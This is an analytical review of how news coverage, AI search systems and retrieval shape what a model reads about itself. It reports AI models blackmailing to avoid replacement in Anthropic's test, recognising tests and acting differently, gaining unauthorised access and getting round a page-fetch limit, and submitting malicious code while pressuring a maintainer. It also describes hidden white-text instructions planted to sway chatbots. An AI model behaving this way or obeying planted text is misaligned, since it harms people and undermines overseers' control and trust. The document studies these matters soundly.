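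Companies promote AI by announcing products and benchmark records, which journalists then report. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Marketers also post directly. Yüce and colleagues found that many of the Reddit posts comparing AI tools came from people promoting their own software. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) found that stories about AI projects on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were mostly neutral, and more often positive than negative.

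Some sources also spread alarm about AI. JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that mainstream coverage of generative AI was mostly positive, while unverified sources were more sensational.

Hype and alarm probably don't cancel out, because publicity is mainly about a model's capabilities and scandal is mainly about its past behavior. A model that reads that it leads every benchmark, and then that it threatens people, has picked up two exaggerations that a near-neutral average tone would not reveal.

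### Incident collections

Some public databases of AI incidents rely largely on press reports. They are useful catalogues of what can go wrong, but like the press they leave out episodes that went well, and the failures they list are mostly those that journalists chose to cover.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) collected 12,385 articles about AI's negative impacts, of which 7,983 came from American outlets and 2,114 from British ones, together 82%. The *Guardian* alone supplied 803. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) gathered 42,853 articles from many more countries, but only 549 came from China, fewer than the 936 from Nigeria. The use of English search terms presumably explains much of this. An incident database built from either sample would contain few incidents involving Chinese models, and a reader might wrongly conclude that those models cause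 less harm.

A developer can sometimes supply the missing denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The company found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding the fourth among transcripts it had missed, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe, which puts the rate at one in 120 million. Both rates are correct, but the first is a much better measure of how Claude behaves in such tests, because Claude had no opportunity to gain such access in most of the 481 million transcripts.

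### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's testing, for Claude Opus 4. In one test the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. Emails implied that a newer AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, and made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that the newer system shared its values.

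The card gives context that changes the meaning of the figure. Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, but the researchers had deliberately removed those options, so it could only choose blackmail or accept being replaced. Anthropic also judged that the worrying behaviour it found did not amount to a major new risk, partly because the model generally preferred to act safely.

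Headlines had less room to describe the test. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) has a fair title that omits the set-up, but the article explains that the emails were fictional. The title of The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* presents the engineer as a real person. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and credited Anthropic with publishing a full safety report.

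PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included two findings in its headline: the 84% figure and outside evaluator Apollo Research's finding that the model deceived strategically more than any other it had studied. According to the system card, Apollo had tested an early version with a severe fault that Anthropic later reduced. Anthropic believed the released model behaved roughly like others on the market, but had no results for it on Apollo's tests. The headline came closer to a false report than the rest of this coverage because it applied a true finding to the wrong version of the model.

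The 84% figure is how often the model blackmailed someone in a situation researchers had built to invite it. How often it would do so in ordinary use depends on how often such situations arise. If one session in ten million were like the test (an invented figure), an 84% rate would mean about one attempt in 12 million sessions. A page that gives only the 84% therefore makes blackmail seem more common than it is.

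A month later Anthropic gave a similar test to other companies' models. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Blackmail in this scenario was therefore common among leading models, but headlines continued to name Claude.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the test, meaning no blackmail. The company credits this result to changes in its safety training. The technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues), is dated 8 May 2026.

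The zero score needs qualifying as much as the 84% figure. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* does not give full results for the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often remarked that it was in a test. The card describes the model's behaviour as almost perfect, with a handful of bad edge cases. The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal states sometimes showed newer models recognising such tests without mentioning it. A model may act differently when it recognises that the engineer is imaginary, so the zero is weaker evidence of how it would act in a real situation than it appears.

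People kept sharing the old number. On 11 May 2026, three days after the technical version appeared, the website Space Daily published *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026), and on 2 August a user reposted an excerpt on the forum Free Republic. The excerpt names Claude Opus 4 and calls the engineer fictional, but it leaves out the later scores. In October, Mark's *'BLACKMAILING HUMANS'* (2026), published on an investment blog, presented blackmail in safety tests as "4 Real Cases".

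Nobody has measured which of these pages search engines rank highest, so what a typical reader sees has to be partly inferred. Someone who saw only the titles would learn that Claude blackmails people. Someone who opened the Axios or *Fortune* article would also learn that the scenario was fictional, but not the scores Anthropic announced in May 2026, because the articles date from 2025. If a user asked a current Claude model whether it blackmails people, and the model relied on the original coverage, it would describe a predecessor's behaviour as its own, even though nothing it had read about the test result was false.

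Opinion on Reddit improved despite press coverage of the test. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the release of Claude 4, the family that includes Opus 4, coincided with the most favourable shift in their data. Negative posts fell by 10.5 percentage points and positive ones rose by 5.3, mostly because programmers liked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

### Bad news from the laboratories

Much of the negative material about AI is accurate, and a model needs it to describe itself truthfully. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. In its own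 assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". If Claude Mythos 5 were asked about its record and had read only favourable pages, its answer would be wrong, and that error would matter more than an exaggerated blackmail rate.

Press accounts of such disclosures can also be accurate. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* has a sensational title, but its summary explains that a misconfigured test had connected the models to the live internet.

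Even when each report is accurate, editors choose what to put first. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four kinds of action and describes their real-world impact as minimal. One kind was submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and another was using link-shortening services to get around a limit on fetching pages. The headline of Stan's (2026) report the next morning, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, was about the first kind, and it seems unlikely that an editor would have chosen a headline about link shorteners instead.

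Reliance on disclosure also skews coverage between developers. A company that looks hard for its models' failures and publishes them provides material for stories about itself, while one that tests little or keeps the results private does not. In the June 2025 comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed as often as Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic had published the test, with its own model as the first example. A model that judged its conduct against its rivals' by counting critical pages would favour the developers who had disclosed least.

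## Audits of which pages AI search systems select

Sharing can distort a model's description of itself only if the model reads pages that people share. To find out which pages AI search systems use, researchers send them thousands of questions and record the pages they cite, usually alongside an ordinary search engine's results for the same questions. The questions in the audits described here cover topics such as sport, medicine, politics and shopping. None of them are about the AI system itself, so applying the results to a model that looks itself up is an inference.

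Citations are also an imperfect record of what a system read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) refers to work by Strauss and colleagues that separates the pages a model appeared to visit from those it cited. The number of citations also depends on where an auditor counts them. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its search results) listed an average of 7.2 pages in a side panel but 5.8 in the text.

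### What search engines rank by

According to Zhang and colleagues, a conventional search engine matches the query against an index of the words on each page, then combines this with link analysis and quality criteria. Google's quality criteria are experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Google has also long said that it favours newer pages when people would expect recent information.

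The classic link measure is PageRank, which Google's founders devised:

score(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(q)/links(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to page p. N is the number of pages on the web, links(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link adds most to p's score when it comes from a page that has a high score and few other links. The formula doesn't count shares, likes or visits. The large social platforms also usually tag links in users' posts so that search engines give those links little or no credit.

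Sharing can still raise a page's score indirectly, if it leads other sites to link to the page. Online discussions can also appear in search results directly, because they are web pages themselves. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found Reddit among Google's ranked results for 42% of 11,000 real search questions. A thread in which hundreds of people complain about a chatbot can therefore rank well even if no journalist reports on it.

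### Obscure sites and familiar ones

Zhang and colleagues put 55,936 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode, and to conventional Google and Bing search. They built most of the queries from topics that were trending in July and August 2025. The AI systems cited fewer pages per answer than the conventional engines returned (4.3 against 10.3), and often different ones. Of the websites in the data, 38% appeared in both kinds of result, 37% only in AI answers and 25% only in conventional results. Grok cited no websites in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%.

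The average of 4.3 may be too low for full questions. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and counted about nine citations per answer overall and 14.7 for ChatGPT. Nine citations is closer to the ten-page case in the earlier arithmetic than to the five-page case.

Zhang's team measured each site's popularity by its position in Tranco, a public ranking of websites. They conclude that every AI system except ChatGPT cites less popular sites than conventional engines do. This is true compared with Google, but not always compared with Bing. The median site ranked 713th for ChatGPT, 746th for Google and 2,412th for Bing. The median sites for Perplexity (1,362nd) and AI Mode (1,809th) were less popular than Google's but more popular than Bing's. Only Grok, Gemini and Copilot (3,912th) had a less popular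 median site than both engines.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 11,500 queries. Google's top result came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in AI Overviews and 32.6% for the first source in Gemini. Across all sources, not just the first, the gap between Google Search and AI Overviews shrank to 1.3 percentage points.

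Zhang and colleagues also describe the AI systems as biased towards "established, well-referenced information environments". This seems to contradict their finding about popularity, but AI systems cite a few sites constantly and many others only once, which explains much of the contradiction. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, 25 sites supplied 24% of all citations. Wikipedia was cited most often, and government sites made up a third of that group's citations. But 59% of all cited sites appeared only once, so a system can rely heavily on Wikipedia and still have an obscure site as its median source.

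Among sites that appeared in both an AI system's citations and a conventional engine's results, 23% ranked first on Bing and 15% on Google. An even spread over about ten results would put roughly 10% in first place, so some of what ranks highly for people also appears in AI answers.

"Well-referenced" here means that a site has many outgoing links, whereas PageRank rewards incoming ones. Zhang's team trained a classifier to tell sites that only AI systems cited from sites that only conventional engines returned, and the most useful features were low popularity and a large number of outgoing links. The comparison left out every site that both kinds of engine used, which removed most of the famous ones. The classifier was also not very accurate, since a third of the sites it labelled as AI-only came from conventional results.

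In a sample of pages, the AI systems' sources were somewhat easier to read and had slightly more structured code, though the two groups overlapped heavily. If these features influence selection, they should help a developer's documentation as much as a news story.

These audits did not measure how widely people shared the cited pages. Tranco ranks whole websites, and a story on an obscure site can be shared more widely than one on a famous site. The audits could have counted the shares of each cited page and of similar pages that the system did not cite.

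### How reliable the sources are

Zhang's team scored the sources' reliability with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which mainly covers news sites. Bing's sources scored highest and Gemini's lowest. Gemini's score was low partly because Wikipedia made up 41% of its citations, and the scale places Wikipedia slightly below the midpoint.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report a more favourable result in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They searched Google for 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 AI Overviews. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the same results pages. Google's first link averaged 0.78, slightly higher than the overviews' sources for the same queries. The overviews' sources scored above the page average because the lower links brought that average down.

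The pages selected also depend on the subject of the question. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that, compared with Google's conventional results, AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often and academic and government health sites less often.

### Forums and social platforms

Much of what people write about AI models is on Reddit, X and similar platforms, so it matters whether AI systems cite them. The share of citations that go to these platforms varies from almost none to about one in seven. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with web search, Perplexity's search service running a Grok model, Google's AI Overviews and ordinary Google results. Of the citations from GPT-4o mini, 27% were to encyclopaedias and reference sites and 7% were to news, but only 0.1% were to social platforms and forums.

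| Study | Where the pages appeared | From social platforms and forums | Includes YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini with search | 0.1% | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Perplexity with Grok | 0.0% | No |
| Huang and colleagues | AI Overviews | 8.5% | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Google's ranked results | 13.4% | No |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews | 14.2% | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | All links on Google's results page | 49.9% | Yes |
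| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Four chatbots | At least 2% | Yes |

The last figure is a minimum because it covers only platforms among the 25 most-cited sites. Reddit supplied 0.87% of the citations in the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied, a smaller share than YouTube, Facebook or Instagram.

Both studies of AI Overviews found that the overviews cite these platforms less often than Google's ordinary results do. Calculated from odds, the selection ratio is about one sixth in Xu's data and 0.6 in Huang's. The ratios probably differ because Huang's team counted the nine or ten ranked results, whereas Xu's data contain about 32 links per results page, presumably including panels of videos and posts. Huang's ratio is therefore the better estimate for comparing the overviews with Google's highest-ranked results. In Xu's data, 30% of the sites in the overviews did not appear anywhere on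 the results page, so neither ratio measures only how the overviews filter Google's results.

The queries also differed. Half of Xu's were about sport. In the 86 overviews about technology, the category closest to questions about an AI model, the platforms' share was above average, at 20%. The platforms made up 53% of all links on those results pages. Huang's questions come from a collection of questions that people typed into Google around 2018, before ChatGPT existed.

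Some platforms are missing because they block access. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, or 21 popular publishers including the *New York Times*, CNN, the BBC and Reuters. All of them use a Google crawler setting to block Gemini from using their pages, though AI Overviews can still use them. A Claude, GPT or Gemini model that looks itself up will therefore miss some sources for reasons unrelated to their quality or popularity.

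A single post can also cause an error even when the average is low. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman's team searched for who had won. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained that claim.

### What survives in the summary

A system can cite a page and use very little of it. Huang's team tested this on 1,100 questions per system. They split each answer into individual factual statements, averaging about 16 per answer, and used a language model to estimate how well each cited page supported each statement. A page's coverage is its average support across all the statements in the answer. They then compared each page with the others cited in the same answer.

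Wikipedia was the site the systems cited most, and its coverage was higher than that of the other sources by 2.6 percentage points in the GPT system, 5.4 in AI Overviews and 9.6 in Perplexity. AI Overviews cited social platforms and forums less often than Google's search results listed them, and when it did cite them, their coverage was 22 points below average. A user who saw a Reddit thread among the sources could easily overestimate how much it had contributed.

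Negative pages also had less influence on the summaries. Their coverage was 13.8 percentage points below average in AI Overviews, 10.1 points below in Perplexity, and 3.7 points below in the GPT system, where the gap could be due to chance. The average page in an AI Overview had coverage of about 45%, so a negative page would have had about 31%. For Google and Perplexity, this final step seems to work against negativity bias.

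However, the measure favours long pages because it uses the passage that best supports each statement, and a long page has more passages to choose from. When Huang and colleagues averaged over passages instead, the apparent penalty for short pages almost vanished. Forum posts are often short, so page length may explain some of their 22-point gap. The study also classified pages by emotional tone, so a calmly worded account of an AI model's misconduct might not count as negative.

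Searching also made the answers sound more certain. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% in AI Overviews. These figures compare answers with each other, not with their sources, so they can't show whether the summaries removed the sources' caution. If the summaries did, a report that a model "may have" leaked data could become a statement that it had.

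### Copies and machine-written pages

Copying makes one event look like several, and an early test showed that AI systems sometimes cite copies even when the original is easy to find. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by journalism researchers at the Tow Center, tested eight AI search tools in early 2025. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. When given any of the excerpts, Google returned the original within the first three results. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

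Some tools linked to a copy of the right article instead of the original. Perplexity Pro did so for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's copy of a *USA Today* article, whose publisher blocks ChatGPT's crawler. The Tow Center did not report how often this happened overall, and newer models have replaced all the tools it tested, but blocking is still common. If Gemini cannot use the BBC's report about an AI model, it may still find another site's retelling. In Acerbi's experiments, negative content survived retelling particularly well.

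Allaham and Diakopoulos ran 19,154 pages cited by AI search systems through a program that detects AI-written text, and it flagged about 16% of them. It flagged 28% of the pages cited by Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, because the program missed 31% of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. Of the flagged pages, 97% came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. The study did not check whether these pages repeated stories from elsewhere. If many did, the less-cited sites would provide fewer independent accounts than their number suggests.

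### Planted falsehoods

A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found chatbots with web search more resistant to false stories than the evidence so far might suggest. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question about each story and a leading one that assumed it was true. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and to four search engines.

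About three quarters of the time, the chatbots debunked the false story. They left it unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though NPR judged the engines leniently, failing a results page only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

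The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them, so they did not succeed by avoiding these sites. Some chatbots evaluated what they found. For example, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. But state-aligned sources were more common in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, so which pages a chatbot selects still seems to matter.

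Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures offered useful context. The test was also small and in English. When NewsGuard used Mandarin prompts, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed that petition. Other tests have been less favourable. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten AI tools repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of answers about elections. Factual errors appeared in nearly 36% of the answers.

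These tests used different questions and standards, so they don't form a trend. The NPR result is still good evidence that current chatbots often reject false reports, including those about AI, but it is much weaker evidence about over-representation. NewsGuard had a fact-check for every story in the test, and a chatbot could in principle find such articles, but nobody publishes a fact-check of a true story about a chatbot's mistake, however rare the mistake is. The political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This may apply to questions about a newly released model, when there are many first impressions and few careful evaluations.

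### Searching for a name

A model that searches for itself is looking up a named subject, as people do with politicians and brands. Grossman and colleagues asked Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up, was known for. AI Overviews and Gemini both cited official sites such as congress.gov less often than Google Search did. AI Overviews cited more from news outlets such as the *New York Times* and Politico, while Gemini cited more from Fandom, a host for fan-written encyclopaedias, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopaedia. About half of all the sources had a credibility rating. Of these, 15.0% of Gemini's were rated questionable, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 10.6% for Google Search.

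Research on companies has found a similar pattern. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in controlled experiments that AI search engines favour third-party coverage over a brand's own pages and social content, while Google does not. If this also applies to AI developers, a model searching for information about itself would read less of its developer's documentation and more reviews and news coverage than a person using Google would.

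More third-party coverage does not necessarily make the answers negative. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google's AI overviews are 44% more likely to trash your brand*, reports figures from BrightEdge, which sells search optimisation to companies worried about such answers and so has little reason to understate the problem. In hundreds of millions of prompts about clothing, electronics and education, 2.3% of AI Overviews and 1.6% of ChatGPT's answers were negative about a brand. Google called the method flawed and the difference between the two products negligible. These low rates may not carry over to AI models, whose failures make the news. BrightEdge's chief executive also said that Google's summaries sometimes bring up complaints that are years old. For an AI model, complaints that old would probably be about a predecessor.

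None of these audits compared the tone of the pages a system selected with the tone of those it passed over, so they cannot provide a selection ratio for negativity. The share of forums is a poor substitute, because the effect of removing forum posts depends largely on what replaces them, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 38% of social posts about a model are negative, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues found on Reddit, and that every other page is a news article, of which 33% are negative, as in Piper and Pearman's North American sample. Cutting the posts' share from 50% to 14%, as in Xu's data, lowers the overall negative share only from 35.5% to 33.7%. If the other pages were reference works and documentation, with an invented negative share of 10%, the same cut would lower it from 24% to 14%.

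The pages also change from one search to the next. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same time, Gemini's two sets of sources had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.46 (the number of pages in both sets divided by the number in at least one). At that level, two lists of ten would share about six pages. AI Overviews scored 0.66 and ordinary Google results 0.78. The sources differ far more between languages. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared all the sites that Google's AI summaries cited for the same questions in Chinese and in English, and found a similarity of only 0.034. The answers were fairly close in meaning, but a model searching for a disputed question about its own conduct could read almost entirely different sites depending on the user's language.

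## Experiments on how models use the pages they retrieve

A model selects what to use from the pages it retrieves. When the pages conflict with each other or with its training, it also has to settle on an answer. Most experiments on these steps used texts about subjects such as libraries, running shoes and sweeteners. A few recent ones used reports of how another agent behaved, which is closer to a model reading about itself.

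### How models retell a story

Acerbi's retelling experiment with British participants used transmission chains, in which each person rewrites the previous person's version of a story. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) mention the common criticism that people outside the laboratory usually learn from several others rather than from one person. A model that reads five pages at once also learns from several sources.

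Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used material from five earlier experiments on humans but replaced the participants with ChatGPT-3 (9 January 2023 version). In most of the tests, the model shortened a story, then shortened its own summary twice. The researchers ran five of these three-step chains per experiment.

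In one story, a girl flying to Australia gets upgraded to business class but sits near a man with a nasty cold. The model's summaries kept negative details at a rate about 12 percentage points higher than positive ones. The summaries also mostly gave ambiguous details a negative meaning, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. In another story, the summaries kept facts about people's relationships at a rate 32 percentage points higher than facts about things like the weather.

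The gap was largest for consumer reports, which the model had to pass on for a friend who wanted to buy the product. It kept warnings of harm, such as that a running shoe's strap could cause a sprained ankle, at a rate 52 percentage points higher than other statements. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the model kept at most 48% of the other statements, and the selection ratio was at least 2.1. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 1.13 for the flight story, where the actual ratio depends on how much the model kept overall. If it had kept 20% of the positive details and 32% of the negative ones (invented figures), the ratio would be 1.6. Some preference for warnings is sensible when a friend is about to buy something.

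Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single summary is enough to produce the bias. But the experiments used one model, one prompt and, for most of the biases, one story. Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought it plausible that later models would behave the same way, but did not test any.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) is the closest newer work, but it used different texts and a different model, so it isn't a replication. Ghafouri and Ferrara had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on "the important parts" of a text 100 times in a row, and repeated each chain 100 times. One text was a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries. On average, fewer than nine of the 26 details they had marked in it survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings. The city's name always survived. Hedges, quotations and percentages disappeared fastest,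 with half-lives of one to three retellings.

The loss of percentages matters most for over-representation. Readers can't properly judge a story from a summary that keeps the model's name and the word "blackmail" but drops the hedges and how often the behavior occurred. People who read the final versions in these chains found them more credible than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts.

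Other results from Gemini differ from the 2023 pattern. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all ten drifted towards the same moderate confidence. Emotional language also faded, particularly morally charged negative emotion. This is consistent with the earlier finding that negative events survive, since a summary can report a disaster without the alarmed tone. An outraged post about a chatbot may therefore become a calm statement that the chatbot did something terrible.

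They also compared arguments presented together with arguments presented alone. When four arguments about a policy appeared in the same text, the two more persuasive ones kept 25% of their key content and the two less persuasive ones kept 14%. When each argument appeared alone, the gap almost vanished. If the same thing happens when a model summarises several pages, the summary could include a vivid incident but leave out a dull, valid point, such as the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

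The task also affects the direction of the bias. According to *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), two plot types that traditionally end badly made up 24% of human stories but only 3% of the stories GPT-4 invented. *Polarization by Default* (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to select social media posts. When told to pick engaging posts, all three preferred negative ones, though OpenAI's did so only slightly. When told to pick informative posts, all three avoided toxic ones. A user who asks for "the most interesting things people say about you" may therefore get a darker answer than one who asks for an accurate overview.

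### When the pages and the training disagree

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when information in a model's context contradicts information in its weights. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which models largely followed the retrieved text. Those experiments mostly used uncontroversial factual questions and trustworthy passages. Following the retrieved text is right for questions about recent events, but a model that readily accepts new facts from the web will also accept new errors, and its training will offer little protection against them.

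Ideally, a model would lower its confidence when the evidence is poor. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested this by giving a model evidence of varying quality and measuring its confidence in its answers. The model used unreliable evidence in its answers, but its confidence did not properly reflect the unreliability. Accurate but incomplete evidence made it slightly more confident, and in most cases its confidence followed much the same pattern as with complete evidence. This result is relevant to over-representation because four true reports of deleted files are accurate but incomplete evidence when they come with no information about the sessions in which no files were lost.

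### Which of two pages wins

Wan and colleagues also studied conflicts between pages. They wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find real web pages on each side. They gave the model one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to use only that text. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. For Llama 2, one of five models tested, the data covered 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs, and each scored paragraph was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs.

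For every model except GPT-4, the best predictor of a win was how closely the paragraph matched the question. Readability had no connection with winning, and sentiment had at most a small one. The researchers then edited paragraphs to see what would change their win rates. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either had no effect or slightly lowered the win rate. Starting the paragraph with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence.

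If this still holds for current models, an article titled "Does Claude blackmail people?" has an advantage over a long system card that covers the test under a technical heading. This would add to any advantage the article already had in the search ranking, which also rewards a close match. But all five models are at least three years old, and GPT-4, the one exception to the pattern, was among the most capable of them.

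The team removed web addresses and publication dates from the pages, so the models could not favour a reliable site or a recent article even if they normally would. Some pages conflicted only because the dates were missing. One page described the collapse of Florida's panther population and another its recovery, and both were accurate when published. A model that reads about the suspension of Claude Fable 5 on one page and its return on another faces the same kind of conflict, but can resolve it if it sees the dates.

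Wan's team presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because earlier work had shown that the order of retrieved passages can sway a model's answer. Averaging removes this effect but doesn't measure it. In a real search the highest-ranked page normally comes first, so a model that favoured early passages would add to any bias in the ranking, while one that favoured late passages would reduce it.

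Each side also had exactly one paragraph, so the win rates can't show whether a model counts four retellings of one incident as one piece of evidence or four.

### A reporter's test on his own website

In the *New York Times* article *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), the paper's reporter Kevin Roose described trying to change what chatbots said about him. After publishing an article about a strange conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, he had found that chatbots described him unfavourably. His theory was that the Sydney article had entered their training data and linked his name with Sydney's downfall.

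*New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* (Price, 2024, The Decoder) reports that experts advised Roose to place positive information about himself on websites that AI systems often use. He also added white text, invisible to human visitors, and coded instructions to his own site, telling AI models to portray him favourably. He concluded that "a paragraph of white text" or a secret message can change chatbots' answers.

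The trial had no control group. Nobody tracked a similar person whose website stayed the same, so the trial can't rule out that the chatbots' answers changed because of day-to-day variation or unannounced updates. Roose also used more than one method, so the trial can't show which worked. A model that follows a hidden instruction has a security flaw, which its developer can try to fix by training it to ignore commands in web pages. That training won't stop a model from repeating a flattering biography, because retrieval is meant to supply the model with information from web pages.

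One of the experts, Mark Riedl, told Roose that chatbots are "highly suggestible". His explanation was about text that a model memorises in training, which would affect only models trained after the text appeared, but text that a model finds by searching can affect its next answer.

### Repeating, believing and acting

After reading an article about the blackmail test, a Claude model may tell the user that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs. It may also believe the claim applies to itself, which would show up as a higher estimate of its own chance of blackmailing someone. Finally, it may act on the claim and become more likely to choose blackmail in a test later in the same conversation. A model can repeat the claim without believing it applies to itself or acting on it.

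No published experiment appears to have given a model real web pages about itself and compared any of these outcomes with a control. The chatbot audits described earlier measured repetition, but of claims about other subjects. The evidence on belief and action comes from experiments that only partly resemble a model reading web pages about itself.

### When bad examples change behaviour

In emergent misalignment, a few examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether it matters how those examples enter the context. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers that gave reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports. The same text appeared either as the assistant's own replies, in a pattern for the model to continue, or as documents to consult. The model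 then answered 64 other questions, and a second model scored each reply for alignment from 0 to 100. Coherent replies that scored below 30 counted as misaligned.

When the model was given the documents, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned. When it was given the examples to continue, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for finance and 32 points higher for sports. Explicitly asking the model to continue the style of the documents raised the rate in a finance test from 0% to 68%. The same request with safe advice of similar length produced no misaligned replies, so the effect required both harmful content and a reason to imitate it.

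They also built a small retrieval system from equal numbers of harmful and safe documents, and gave the model eight of them. When they presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of the model's answers to finance questions and 2.6% of its answers to sports questions were unsafe. When they asked the model to continue in the same manner, the figures were 18.8% and 54.5%.

Models normally receive web pages as reference material, so these results suggest that an article about a badly behaved chatbot is unlikely to make a model that reads it behave badly, probably even if the article quotes the chatbot. Liu and colleagues found that harmful questions and answers had no effect when they were labelled as negative examples or as cases involving somebody else. However, the texts contained bad advice rather than reports about AI, so a model had no reason to see them as descriptions of itself.

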